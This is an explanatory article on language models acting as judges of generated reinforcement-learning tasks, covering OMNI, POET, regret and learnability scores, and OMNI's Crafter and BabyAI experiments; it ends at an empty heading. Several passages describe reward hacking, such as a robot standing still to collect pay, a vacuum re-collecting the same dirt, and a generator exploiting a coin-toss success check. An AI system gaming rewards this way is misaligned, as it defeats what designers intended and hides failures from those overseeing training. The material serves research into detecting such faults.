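# Foundation models as judges of which generated tasks an agent should train on

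## What a judge of generated training tasks has to decide

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that brought high reward become more likely. For most of the field's history, people wrote the environments and rewards themselves. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models, and vision-language models (which take in images as well as text), to propose what an agent should practise next, and have used a model as a judge to decide which proposals are worth training on. The judge has to reject tasks that would teach the agent nothing or the wrong thing.

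### Agent, environment, reward

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) set a simulated robot the task of crossing a bridge between two platforms 50 metres apart. The bridge is 2 metres wide and made of coloured segments with 2-metre gaps between them. The robot can go forward or backward, turn either way, jump, or do nothing. At each time step it receives its joint readings and a small camera image, then picks one of these six actions. Its policy maps what it observes to what it does, and training changes that policy. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most reinforcement learning algorithms repeat a cycle of observing the state, acting, and observing the next state and the reward. A rollout is one attempt from start to end, and the success rate, p, is the share of rollouts in which the robot gets across.

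The reward on the bridge gives the robot something for every time step it stays up, and something more for getting closer to the far platform. A fall ends the rollout. A separate piece of code, the success check, tests only whether the robot has reached the far platform. A beginner never gets that far and would learn nothing from a reward for arrival alone, so the reward has to guide it there gradually. The check only has to return the right answer, and Faldor and colleagues add that it is harder to exploit because the agent does not train on it.

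A task consists of a goal, an environment and a reward rule. This also holds when the agent is a language model. In an early 2026 piece for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the business of building such tasks. They give the example of a code repository with failing tests, where the environment supplies the files and tools, the model edits the code, and a grader runs the tests. They also warn that people in the industry use "task" and "environment" loosely. Training of this kind has become very large. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one run of more than 100 million rollouts, or attempts, in four weeks, far more than any team of people could watch.

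An untrained agent may be unable to learn to cross a hard bridge, so the order of tasks matters. A curriculum is the changing selection of tasks an agent trains on. In one of Faldor and colleagues' runs, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. It then started from the policy it had learned on the moving segments and learned to cross a bridge that had both.

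### An endless supply, most of it useless

Open-ended learning is the attempt to build systems that never stop producing new challenges and learning from them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) calls a system open-ended for a given observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if less predictable ones always lie ahead, and learnable if seeing more of the past ones makes the next easier to predict. A television that shows pure noise fails because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and nothing new follows. A television that switches at random between unrelated channels stays surprising, but it also fails because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. A task generator can fail in either way, by producing the same bridge in a thousand different colors or by producing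 unconnected worlds that never build on one another.

The case for a judge starts with the number of possible tasks. A generator that can write any program as an environment can write a bridge with gaps of 2 metres, 2.01 metres, 2.02 metres and so on, including every gap too wide to jump. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) expect most randomly drawn tasks to be impossible, or at least too hard for the agent at present. Removing those tasks isn't enough, because an agent could spend forever on tasks it can learn but doesn't need to. The paper's example is rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations.

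This argument applies to random draws, and language models do not write tasks at random. They imitate what people write, so they produce much less nonsense, but some of their tasks look sensible and are not, and a judge that goes by appearance will accept them. According to *AutoGym* (2026), models of comparable ability can often solve tasks that a language model wrote in a single pass, however convoluted the wording, so the difficulty is largely superficial. A lab researcher described a similar problem to Barber and Denain with websites cloned for training, where people have a model hastily build a buggy copy that turns out to be useless.

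### Four faults

A generated task can be bad in four ways, and the bridge can show each of them.

- Trivial: the bridge has no gaps, and the robot already crosses gaps every time.
- Unsolvable: one gap is wider than the longest jump the robot's body allows.
- Redundant: the bridge is last week's bridge with the segments repainted.
- Degenerately rewarded: the robot can stand on the first platform until time runs out and collect its pay for staying up.

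These categories are harder to separate than the examples suggest. Whether a task is trivial depends on the agent, and a good task becomes trivial once the agent has learned it. An agent fails repeatedly both at unsolvable tasks and at tasks that are only too hard for now, so its failures alone don't show which kind a task is. Even the repainted bridge may not be redundant, because, as Faldor and colleagues point out, a robot trained among certain colours may do badly in a world that differs only in colour.

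The reward for staying up comes from the bridge task that Faldor and colleagues gave their system as a starting example. A robot that crosses gets more reward than one that stands still, because it is also rewarded for progress. But each jump risks a fall, which ends all further reward, so a robot that jumps poorly is better off staying where it is. In their run, the robot learned to cross anyway. A flaw in a reward can be harmless to one agent but leave another stuck, which makes it hard to judge from the task alone.

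Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, survey how developers check generated environments and group the checks under four headings, three of which cover the same four faults. Correctness requires that a task have a valid solution and a reliable verifier, which rules out unsolvable tasks and degenerate rewards. Diversity means coverage without redundancy. Complexity means that tasks are neither too simple nor systematically impossible. The fourth, fidelity, means resemblance to the real system, and a task can lack it without having any of the four faults. They find the methods for checking correctness well established and those for the other three still preliminary.

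Researchers usually say that a good task is learnable and interesting. A task is learnable when it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agent to improve on now. This is narrower than Hughes and colleagues' use of the word, because it concerns one agent and one task at one time. Zhang and colleagues roughly define an interesting task as one that is worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel, and they doubt that anyone can define it much more precisely. Earlier attempts to express interestingness as a formula failed once a system optimised the formula. For example, an agent optimising a novelty score can produce many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. They propose asking a language model instead, because it has been trained on a great deal of human writing about what is interesting and what is dull. They call a model prompted in this way a model of interestingness. The proposal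 assumes that what people find worth learning also helps a simulated robot progress, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Where a model can give a verdict

Most systems that generate tasks follow some version of the same pipeline. The details below are those of OMNI-EPIC.

1. The generator, a language model, proposes a task in words. It sees a sample from the archive, the stored record of earlier tasks and of how the agent did on them. A model's opinion about what is worth learning already enters at this point, through the instructions in the prompt.
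2. A language model turns the description into code for the world, the reward, the end of a rollout and the success check.
3. The computer runs the code. If it crashes, the error message goes back to the model for repair, up to five times, after which the system drops the task. No judgement is necessary here, but the test is weak: a bridge with an impossible gap runs without any error.
4. The judge compares the task and its code with the most similar tasks in the archive and answers yes or no. After a no, the system discards the task untrained.
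5. The agent trains on the task, for about an hour on two graphics processors.
6. The success check decides whether the agent has done it. A vision-language model that looks at images of the rollout could take the place of the code.
7. The task goes into the archive with its result. A failed task may first return to the generator for changes, such as a simpler world or a different reward.

The verdict in step 4 is a forecast of whether a task is worth training on. Its appeal is that it takes little compute and comes before training, which takes much more. If the judge accepts a bad task, the agent's training leaves a result that somebody could inspect, but a wrongly rejected task goes unnoticed unless somebody trains on rejected tasks to find out. The judge's criteria also depend on its prompt. OMNI-EPIC's prompt lets the judge accept a task for any one of several reasons, including novelty,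 usefulness and being fun to watch, but does not tell it to check whether the robot can complete the task or could collect the reward without doing so.

The success rate measured after training replaces the forecast, but it applies only to one agent, at one stage, under one success check. If a model wrote the check and got it wrong, a success rate of 100% may result solely from that error.

A task can be judged before or after an agent attempts it, and the verdict can rest on a model's opinion or on execution. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) uses a model's opinion at both stages. Before any attempt, the model scores each candidate task from 1 to 5 on quality, realism, verifiability and stability, and says whether it is solvable. A task is kept only if every score exceeds 3 and the model judges it solvable. After an agent has attempted the remaining tasks, a model reads the rollouts and decides whether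 the agent completed them. *Meta-Task* (2026) has a model read only the successful attempts and check for genuine problem-solving, which can catch a degenerate reward after the fact. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) instead uses execution before training begins. Each task comes with a validation program that carries out the desired process on a copy of a website. If the program succeeds, the task is feasible, and its result becomes the basis of the success check. This is much stronger evidence of solvability than a model's opinion, but it doesn't show whether the task is worth doing.

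### Before model judges

Measurement alone carried one influential system a long way. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, had an algorithm invent obstacle courses for a two-legged walker. A course was a short list of numbers, such as the width of the gaps and the height of the stumps. Once a walker scored 200 on its own course, the algorithm could change some of the numbers at random and try the walker on the new versions. A version survived only if

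50 ≤ score ≤ 300.

A course was too hard for now if the walker scored below 50, and too easy if it scored above 300. A walker solved a course by reaching the end with 230 points, so the upper limit still admitted some courses that the walker could already finish. The algorithm gave priority to the most novel candidates. *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020) notes that such a band is possible because the walker's reward is continuous. If a task rewards only success, a single attempt can have just two scores, and neither falls between too hard and too easy.

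The courses this process produced were hard. Wang and colleagues took three that their walkers had solved and trained new walkers on each from scratch, five times. The best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The new walkers learned to go forward and then freeze in front of the obstacle, because a fall lost them 100 points. One put a foot down into the first wide gap and balanced there until time ran out. So the curriculum mattered a great deal, at least for this walker and this training method, and even with a reward that people had written by hand, walkers could settle for standing still.

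POET didn't need a judge because its designers had made most of the decisions in advance. They wrote one reward for all courses, and any list of numbers within the limits produced a course that ran. When a model writes each world and reward as code, there is no guarantee that the world will run or that the reward will be right.

The older safeguard is a person who reads the task, and the companies that sell training tasks to AI developers still rely on it. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, because a model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes. If the model always fails, a second person can try to solve the task blind, and a success shows that the task is feasible. The interviewees' most consistent concern was reward hacking, where a model collects the reward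 without doing the work, and one founder described a great many rounds of checking to make tasks robust against it. The founders and researchers also named quality control as their main obstacle to growth. Zhang and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that in open-ended learning there are too many tasks, and the agent's level shifts too much, for people to arrange a curriculum by hand.

### What could show that a judge works

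A model judge does the reader's job but can't try the task out, and the open question is how many bad tasks it passes when no person checks. Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Theoretical analysis can address which of the four faults are detectable from success rates and which require a judgment. In controlled experiments, researchers train agents with and without the judge to test whether it improves what the agent learns or only makes the archive more varied. Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's verdicts and with later training results can show how often they agree and which way the judge errs when they don't. Audits provide the most direct evidence, because someone opens the tasks that passed and counts the broken ones, the duplicates and those that reward an agent for doing nothing useful. Developers' reports from large-scale training can show which checks companies found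 worthwhile, but developers choose what to publish and seldom describe the bad tasks they failed to catch.

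## Theory: what success rates can show and what needs an opinion

A robot that crosses a bridge in 40 of 100 rollouts has a measured success rate p of 0.4. Several methods use such numbers to choose what to train on next. These methods rely only on what agents did, not on anyone's opinion of the task, so they cannot distinguish a good task from a bad one when both produce the same results.

### Regret

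One might simply train an agent on whatever it does worst. But a program that invents worlds to lower the agent's reward often invents unsolvable ones, as Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues note in *No Regrets* (2024). Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with the best possible agent on the same task:

regret = best achievable return − the agent's return

The return is the total reward from a rollout, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and timing makes no difference, regret is p* − p, where p* is the best possible agent's success rate and p is the current agent's. If no robot could cross a bridge, p* is 0, so regret is 0. If a perfect robot would always cross the bridge but this robot always falls, regret is 1. True regret therefore distinguishes these two cases, even though this robot's success rate is 0 in both.

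Nobody knows p* for a new task, so *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) trains a second agent in the same worlds and uses the gap between the two agents' rewards. The program that builds the worlds gets the most reward for worlds that are difficult but solvable, because there is a gap only if one agent succeeds. If both fail, the gap is zero whether the world is impossible or just too hard for both agents.

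Other systems estimate regret as the difference between the highest return an agent has ever had on a task and its average return. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can favour tasks whose outcome depends on chance. Suppose a bridge collapses at random half the time. The best return is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the estimated regret stays at 0.5 even though no robot could average more than 0.5.

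Rutherford and colleagues tested two widely used estimates of regret on a simulated robot that navigates mazes using laser range readings. Both estimates depend on the robot's forecasts of its future reward. The researchers collected 2,500 mazes, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and checked which ones each estimate ranked highly. One estimate did not correlate with whether the robot could solve a maze sometimes but not always, and correlated slightly with plain success. The other did somewhat better, but was so noisy that it ranked many mastered mazes alongside the useful ones. The researchers suspect that the robot forecasts badly because it sees little of the maze at a time. The problem lies in the estimates rather than in regret itself, since regret worked well where they could compute it exactly.

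### The learnability score

Rutherford and colleagues propose a simpler score, which they take from Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*:

learnability = p(1 − p)

The score, p(1 − p), is 0 at p = 0, peaks at 0.25 at p = 0.5, and falls to 0.0475, about a fifth of the maximum, at p = 0.95. The reasoning is that p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room left for improvement, so their product is a rough forecast of how much the agent will improve with practice. The product is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which measures how inconsistent the agent is.

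Tzannetos and colleagues derived the score for a very simple learner. Each task lasts one step and offers two actions, one of which reaches the goal with some fixed probability while the other never does. The agent learns by REINFORCE, an early algorithm that makes an action more likely when reward follows it. The expected improvement from one attempt is then

2η · p · (1 − p/p*)

where η is the size of the learning step. If the best possible agent always succeeds, p* = 1 and the expression is proportional to p(1 − p). The curriculum rule that they propose for the general case scores each task by p(p* − p), which drops to zero once the agent is as good as any agent could be. In practice they set p* to 1 because they don't know it, and a footnote warns that this can go wrong when p* is below 0.5.

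Suppose random gusts of wind prevent any robot from crossing the bridge more than 40% of the time. The general score peaks at p = 0.2 and falls to zero at p = 0.4. But p(1 − p) rises from 0.16 to 0.24 as p goes from 0.2 to 0.4, so by that measure the bridge looks most valuable when the robot has nothing left to learn from it.

Both factors in the product p(1 − p) matter. In one of Tzannetos and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to steer a point through a gate. After a million training steps, agents trained on tasks with high p(1 − p) succeeded 84% of the time, against 36% for agents given random tasks. Choosing tasks by p alone, which favours easy ones, gave 50%, and choosing by 1 − p alone, which favours hard ones, gave 1%. In a grid puzzle the product's lead over random choice was smaller, 76% against 64%. Because p had to be measured, the method used 17 million simulation steps in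 total for the gate and 34 million for the puzzle, while random choice needed only the million used for training. A version that used fewer steps, by replacing the measured p with the agent's own forecast, reached 71% on both.

Rutherford and colleagues' method tests the agent on 5,000 random levels by default, keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. The method beat those based on estimated regret in four sets of environments. Researchers still use the score. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) reports it as a measure of how close tasks are to the edge of an agent's ability, and Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, use it to pick the levels from which a language model writes new ones.

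### Learning progress

A success rate of 0.5 may belong to an agent that is improving quickly or to one that has been stuck for weeks. Learning progress distinguishes them by asking how p has changed. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, compute it from two moving averages. After each test of the agent, they update

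p_fast ← α · (latest success rate) + (1 − α) · p_fast

p_slow ← α · p_fast + (1 − α) · p_slow

learning progress = p_fast − p_slow

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the newest result gets. If p_fast has reached 0.45 while p_slow is still at 0.30, learning progress is 0.15. Once success levels off, the averages meet and learning progress returns to zero. Kanitscheider and colleagues also tried the absolute value of the difference, so that a task the agent is forgetting attracts training too. Without it, their agent went through cycles of losing and relearning much of what it knew.

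Kanitscheider and colleagues trained an agent to fetch any of 107 items in the game Minecraft. When they chose items by the absolute value and added a bonus for obtaining things the agent could not yet reliably get, the agent exceeded a 5% success rate on 82 items. With random choice and no bonus, it did so on 17, though the bonus accounts for part of the difference. They ran each condition once, because a run took three weeks on 32 graphics processors and they had found little variation between runs.

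Learning progress is harder to measure than p. Two estimates of a steady success rate of 0.5, each from 200 attempts, will differ by about four percentage points on average by chance, and taking the absolute value makes that difference look like progress. Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise but delays the detection of real changes. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, note that most methods use past progress as a substitute for future progress, which is what a curriculum needs. Testing every task regularly also becomes impractical when there are very many. They instead train a language model to predict the agent's success from the wording of a goal, so that one result also updates the estimates for similar goals.

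### Four faults and two look-alikes

The measures disagree most clearly about a coin flip. If the task is to call a fair coin, p stays at 0.5 and p(1 − p) at its maximum of 0.25, but learning progress and true regret are both zero. Kanitscheider and colleagues describe a less artificial case in Minecraft, where an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If a fifth of its starts are in one, a perfect agent succeeds 20% of the time, and p(1 − p) stays at 0.16 even though the agent has nothing left to learn. p can mislead in a related way when a model predicts it instead of measuring it. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a prediction near one half may be an average over very easy and very hard questions that the predictor can't tell apart.

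The table lists what each measure would show for the four faults, the coin flip, and the good task that is too hard for now.

| Task | p | p(1 − p) | Learning progress | True regret | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | near 1 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | A few attempts |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reasoning from the rules of the world |
| Too hard for now | 0 | 0 | 0 | up to 1 | One genuine success by anyone |
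| Coin flip | 0.5 for ever | 0.25 for ever | 0, apart from noise | 0 | Many attempts without progress, then a look at the rules |
| Redundant but not yet mastered | rising | high on the way up | positive | shrinking | Comparison with earlier tasks |
| Degenerate reward and success check | rising | high on the way up | positive | shrinking | Reading the code or watching rollouts |

Measuring success rates works well for identifying trivial tasks. It also shows that an agent is making no progress on a task decided by a coin flip, but the success rate would be just as flat for an agent stuck halfway through a learnable task. In either case, more training of the same kind is currently a waste.

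Repeated failure is much harder to interpret. If the true success rate is 0.02, the chance that 50 independent rollouts all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and it takes 149 rollouts to bring that chance below 5%. Even if the true rate were known to be exactly 0, that would describe only the current agent. The agent may also fail because it ignores the goal. In the game Mitsides and colleagues use, an agent can earn reward for ordinary actions such as eating, so it may not pursue the goal of a new level, and its record then looks the same as if the level were too hard. No number of failures proves a task impossible, though one genuine success by any agent or person proves it solvable. Proving impossibility requires analyzing the task, for example by working out how far the robot can jump and comparing that with the width of the gap.

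An agent can earn high reward without learning the intended task if the reward is flawed. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt. It might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. The amount of dirt collected would rise steadily, as it would if the robot were cleaning properly, so any measure computed from it would indicate learning. If a separate success check tests whether the floor is clean, high reward with no success reveals the flaw. But when the same model writes both the reward and the check, it may make the same mistake in both, and then no number derived from them can expose it.

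These measures are least suited to detecting redundancy. Tzannetos and colleagues' derivation assumes that practising one task doesn't affect any other. Under that assumption no task can be redundant, so their formula has no term for redundancy, and they leave related tasks to future work. If repainting the bridge makes no difference to the robot, p is near 1 at once and the task looks trivial. If the paint confuses the robot, p may start at 0.5 and climb, as it would on an ideal training task, but the practice is useful only if the robot will need to cross bridges of other colours. When Zhang and colleagues padded a version of the game Crafter with numerical repeats, such as collecting more wood, choosing tasks by learning progress led the agent to train on the repeats.

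One could measure redundancy directly by training two copies of the agent, one with the new task and one without, and comparing them on all other tasks, but this would require a training run for every candidate. Gaven and colleagues' predictor provides part of this information with less compute, because it learns which goals tend to improve together. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that p(1 − p) does not measure novelty or diversity of meaning, and suggests adding statistics on how similar the texts of tasks are. These will catch near-copies, but tasks with similar texts can still differ in whether the agent can do them. Changing a bridge's gap from 2 metres to 20 adds one character to the text and makes the bridge impossible to cross.

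So rollouts alone can identify trivial tasks and confirm that a task is solvable. Detecting impossible tasks and degenerate rewards usually requires a person or model to read the task or watch the attempts. So does detecting redundant tasks when the agent still has something small to learn from them. Whether a task is impossible or its reward is degenerate is a matter of fact, but whether a small lesson is worth learning is partly a matter of opinion.

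### Why not write a better formula?

Learning progress ignores whether a task is worth learning, and Zhang and colleagues think any formula that tries to include this will fail. They cite Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An algorithm that searches for high scores will find whatever gets them, including things the designer did not intend. The learnability score, p(1 − p), would be easy to exploit, because a generator trained to write tasks that score highly could put a coin toss in the success check and get the maximum score indefinitely.

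The most ambitious of the older formulas is that of Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*. It starts from an observer that stores everything it has seen and tries to describe it in as few bits as possible. A regularity makes a shorter description possible. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is a short rule that greatly compresses records of falling apples. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer when the observer can describe it briefly. Data is interesting while the description is still getting shorter:

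interestingness of data D at time t ∝ rate at which the observer's description of D is shrinking

A curious agent is rewarded in proportion to the bits it saves by learning to compress its experience better, so it looks for experiences with patterns it has not yet found. This formula handles two cases that simpler ones get wrong. An agent in a dark room can already compress its experience almost completely, so it has no improvement left to make and earns no reward. White noise is completely unpredictable, but an agent watching it also earns no reward, because it can never learn to compress the noise. A coin flip has zero learning progress for the same reason.

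But compression progress measures how much an observer is learning, and an observer can learn a lot that is of no use to anyone. A robot that studies how one household after another arranges its cutlery will keep finding small patterns that let it compress its observations further. Schmidhuber's partial answer is that the agent turns away when something else offers more progress for less effort. He also acknowledges that the approach assumes better explanations of the past can only help with later problems. The approach relies heavily on that assumption when the space of tasks includes endless tasks like learning cutlery arrangements.

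Zhang and colleagues propose a model of interestingness instead of a formula. Their argument against formulas is persuasive, but it also applies to models. A model's verdict is a measure too, and a system that searches for tasks that the model rates highly will find some that it overrates. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make this objection to models of interestingness in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They argue that such a model is only a proxy for human judgement, and that a system guided by it may produce things that are novel but uninformative, misleading or repetitive. Theirs is a position paper, and it doesn't test this claim experimentally.

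The seriousness of the problem depends on how strongly the rest of the system optimizes for the judge's approval. If nobody trains the generator to score well with the judge, the pressure is mild. Selection still creates some, because the tasks accepted from a thousand proposals will include a disproportionate share of those the judge overrates. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to distrust formulas, but the case for a model judge needs separate evidence.

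### When the observer is a model

The definition of open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues give, by novelty and learnability for an observer, contains no formula for interestingness. In symbols, write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting a system's product number T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ beyond T with

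ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

and learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

In other words, something harder to predict always comes eventually, and having seen more always helps the observer predict. The choice of error measure determines what counts as interesting. Their example is a research student who reads another laboratory's papers for the methods and ignores the font. Similarly, a bridge in an unforeseen colour is novel if the error measure counts colour and a repeat if it doesn't. Under this definition, whoever chooses the observer therefore decides what is redundant.

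The observer's knowledge matters too. Someone who knew perfect play in Go, and judged programs by their results against it, would never find a new Go program novel. An average player would at some point stop being able to learn from new programs. A language model's training data covers far more about bridges than a simulated robot will ever learn, so a task can be familiar to the model and new to the robot. A task can also be new to the model and familiar to the robot, if only the story around it is new. Memory is a further limit. A person who reads through Wikipedia eventually forgets the early articles and no longer benefits from having read them. Similarly, a judge that sees only a few tasks from the archive may accept as new a task that the archive already holds.

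Hughes and colleagues welcome language models as judges of novelty and learnability. They also list two other ways to apply the definition: asking people, and training a predictor on the products and recording its errors. The predictor's errors would measure novelty and learnability as defined. A language model asked whether a task is new gives an opinion about what such a measurement would show, and that opinion needs to be checked against something else.

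They call an observer that sits inside the system and steers it a proxy observer, and they allow a system to observe itself. Their example is AlphaGo, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. But the rules of Go determined who won, whatever the program predicted. A model that both writes tasks and judges them has no such independent check unless an agent's attempts or some other test provide one. The definition also requires the observer to fix its error measure in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise the observer could ignore what the system produces and find novelty in things it made up itself.

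### Control against creativity

A judge is also a means of control, and Ecoffet and colleagues argue that control and creativity are in tension in any open-ended system. Ordinary training optimises towards a set goal, but the designer of an open-ended system chooses only the conditions under which new things arise, much as a regulator does in an economy. The incentives built into the search may not match what the designer wanted, and the agents that emerge may pursue goals that match neither. Biological evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think much of what is valuable in human life results from that divergence, so they don't assume that tighter control is always better.

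They compare two societies trying to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides who works on what and who may know about it. The agency would probably stifle the discovery it wants, while the free society might also publish a method for making weapons. The comparison suggests that a judge that accepts only familiar, obviously sensible training tasks will stop more bad ones, but may also reject an unfamiliar task that would have been a step towards something hard.

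Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether anyone can resolve the tension, and they give examples from nature on both sides. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and tamed foxes within 30 generations, which suggests that people can steer the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But cane toads, released in Australia to control a pest, did great ecological damage without controlling it. Sheth and colleagues, by contrast, argue that gains in any two of safety, speed and novelty must come at the expense of the third. They support this with examples rather than a proof, and they accept that art and games can tolerate looser control than robotics. In response to the view that safety measures will either fail or stifle open-ended systems, they argue that early analysis of the risks need not mean broad restrictions, and may prevent heavier regulation after something goes wrong.

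Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system is no longer open-ended for people once they can't understand what it produces, because they can no longer learn from it. Keeping its output understandable to people is therefore part of what makes the system creative, as well as a way to control it. This holds only while people are the observers. If a model replaces them, the system can keep meeting the definition long after its tasks have stopped making sense to people.

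## Experiments on choosing from a list of tasks

Researchers can test whether a model's judgment adds anything to measured success rates by fixing a list of tasks, hiding bad ones among them, and training identical agents with and without the judge. Zhang and colleagues did this for OMNI in 2023, in the first controlled test of a model judge. People had already written the tasks and their rewards, so the judge only had to identify which tasks were interesting for an agent with a given set of skills.

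### How OMNI turns an opinion into a choice

OMNI first gives each task a sampling weight based on learning progress, then modifies the weights using the judge's verdicts. The judge's prompt contains instructions, a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well, and the tasks to rate. The judge was a language model, GPT-3 (2020) in one game and GPT-4 (2023) in another. A model working from descriptions like these can reject "collect 8 coal" for an agent that already collects coal, but it can't detect a flaw that they don't mention.

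Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024), in *Syllabus*, a software library that includes a version of OMNI, describe the order of the questions. The model starts from the task with the highest success rate and sorts the others into interesting and uninteresting, given that the agent is good at that one. OMNI then applies a simple rule:

new weight = old weight × 1 if the task is interesting

new weight = old weight × 0.001 if the task is boring

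Suppose 10 interesting and 60 boring tasks all have a weight of 1. Without the judge, about 14% of samples are interesting tasks. The judge cuts the weight of each boring task to 0.001, for a combined weight of 0.06, which raises the interesting share to about 99% (10/10.06). A task wrongly judged boring then comes up about once in 10,000 draws. This is close to a ban, though the judgment can change as the agent's success rates change.

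The rule multiplies a task's existing weight by the judge's output, so the judge can't promote a task whose weight is zero. Learning progress therefore has to filter out tasks the agent has mastered and tasks it never completes, while the judge has to filter out redundant ones. The experiment tests the judge only on redundancy, one of the four faults a generated task can have.

### Crafter and BabyAI

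The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with GPT-3 as the judge. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks as interesting. In six, the agent collects wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond or water. In another six, it makes a pickaxe or a sword out of wood, stone or iron, and in the last three it places a table, a furnace or a stone. Many of these tasks depend on others. For example, the agent needs iron to make an iron pickaxe, and it can mine iron only with a stone pickaxe.

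The researchers mixed the 15 interesting tasks with 90 numerical repeats, such as collecting several pieces of coal instead of one, and 1,023 tasks whose success rate they fixed at zero. An agent that picks uniformly at random from this list chooses an impossible task about 91% of the time and an interesting one just over 1% of the time. The agent trained by playing a game of Simon Says. It received one task after another, with up to 300 steps for each, and earned 1 point for a success and lost 1 for a failure.

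Zhang and colleagues trained with each method 10 times, using a different random seed each time. They also tested the methods in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows short written instructions. There, the list had 1,364 tasks and GPT-4 was the judge.

| Method | Crafter: all tasks learned, of 105 possible | Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 |
|---|---|---|---|
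| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| OMNI (learning progress and judge) | 82 | 14 | 8 |

Most of the improvement in Crafter came from learning progress, which raised the total from 4 to 55 by steering the agent away from impossible tasks. Adding the judge raised the total to 82, and the total among the interesting tasks from 9 to 14.

The count of interesting tasks could look circular, since the judge favours the kind of task being counted. The total count avoids this problem because 90 of the 105 possible tasks are repeats that the judge was supposed to suppress. Subtracting the interesting tasks from the total shows that OMNI's agents learned about 68 of the repeats, while agents using learning progress alone learned about 46. OMNI's agents learned more of the repeats despite practising them less, probably because skills carry over. An agent that can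 mine iron has already learned most of what it needs to mine three pieces, whereas practice at collecting more wood does little to help it reach iron.

The methods rank in the same order on BabyAI, but the evidence is weaker. Although OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned, the gain was four tasks out of 1,364, and the agent learned less than 1% of the list under every method.

### How good the judge had to be

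Zhang and colleagues also replaced the judge with an oracle, the designers' own labels of which tasks were interesting or boring. Agents trained with the model's judgments did nearly as well as agents trained with the oracle. Any mistakes the model made on this list therefore did little harm to the agents' performance, and a more capable model could have done only slightly better.

But the list was easy to filter, because a program much simpler than a language model can detect from the wording that "collect 8 coal" resembles "collect 1 coal". The researchers tried a filter based on sentence embeddings, which turn each task's description into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two descriptions are. On the numerical repeats, this filter did as well as the language model. The main result in Crafter is therefore good evidence for removing near-copies, but not for the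 more ambitious idea that a language model's sense of what people find interesting helps.

A second version of the list gives better evidence for that idea. In this version the boring tasks were compounds of simpler ones, and the embedding filter did worse than the language model. A description that combines two familiar tasks may not look much like either, so recognising that the combination adds little requires some understanding of what the parts involve.

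The judge had more trouble with synonyms. The agent in Crafter didn't understand English, so even if it could already collect wood, it might have to learn from scratch what a task called "gather wood" meant. The model rated tasks as if the agent understood language and had nothing to learn from a synonym. OMNI did not beat learning progress on every measure until the researchers changed the prompt.

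This is a small example of an objection in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026). The paper argues that OMNI in effect selects tasks a person would want to learn next, but what produces learning progress in a person need not produce it in an artificial agent. In the synonym test, the researchers could correct the mismatch by describing the agent better. They knew where to look because they had written the synonyms themselves, and a mismatch that nobody had introduced deliberately would be harder to find.

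Planting the bad tasks makes the experiment easy to interpret but limits what the results can show. The designers decided in advance what counted as boring, and the oracle test compares the model with those decisions, which other people might not share. The impossible tasks had a success rate of exactly zero, which is the easiest case for learning progress. The designers planted no faulty rewards, so the results don't show whether a judge would catch one.

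### A rerun, and a stronger baseline

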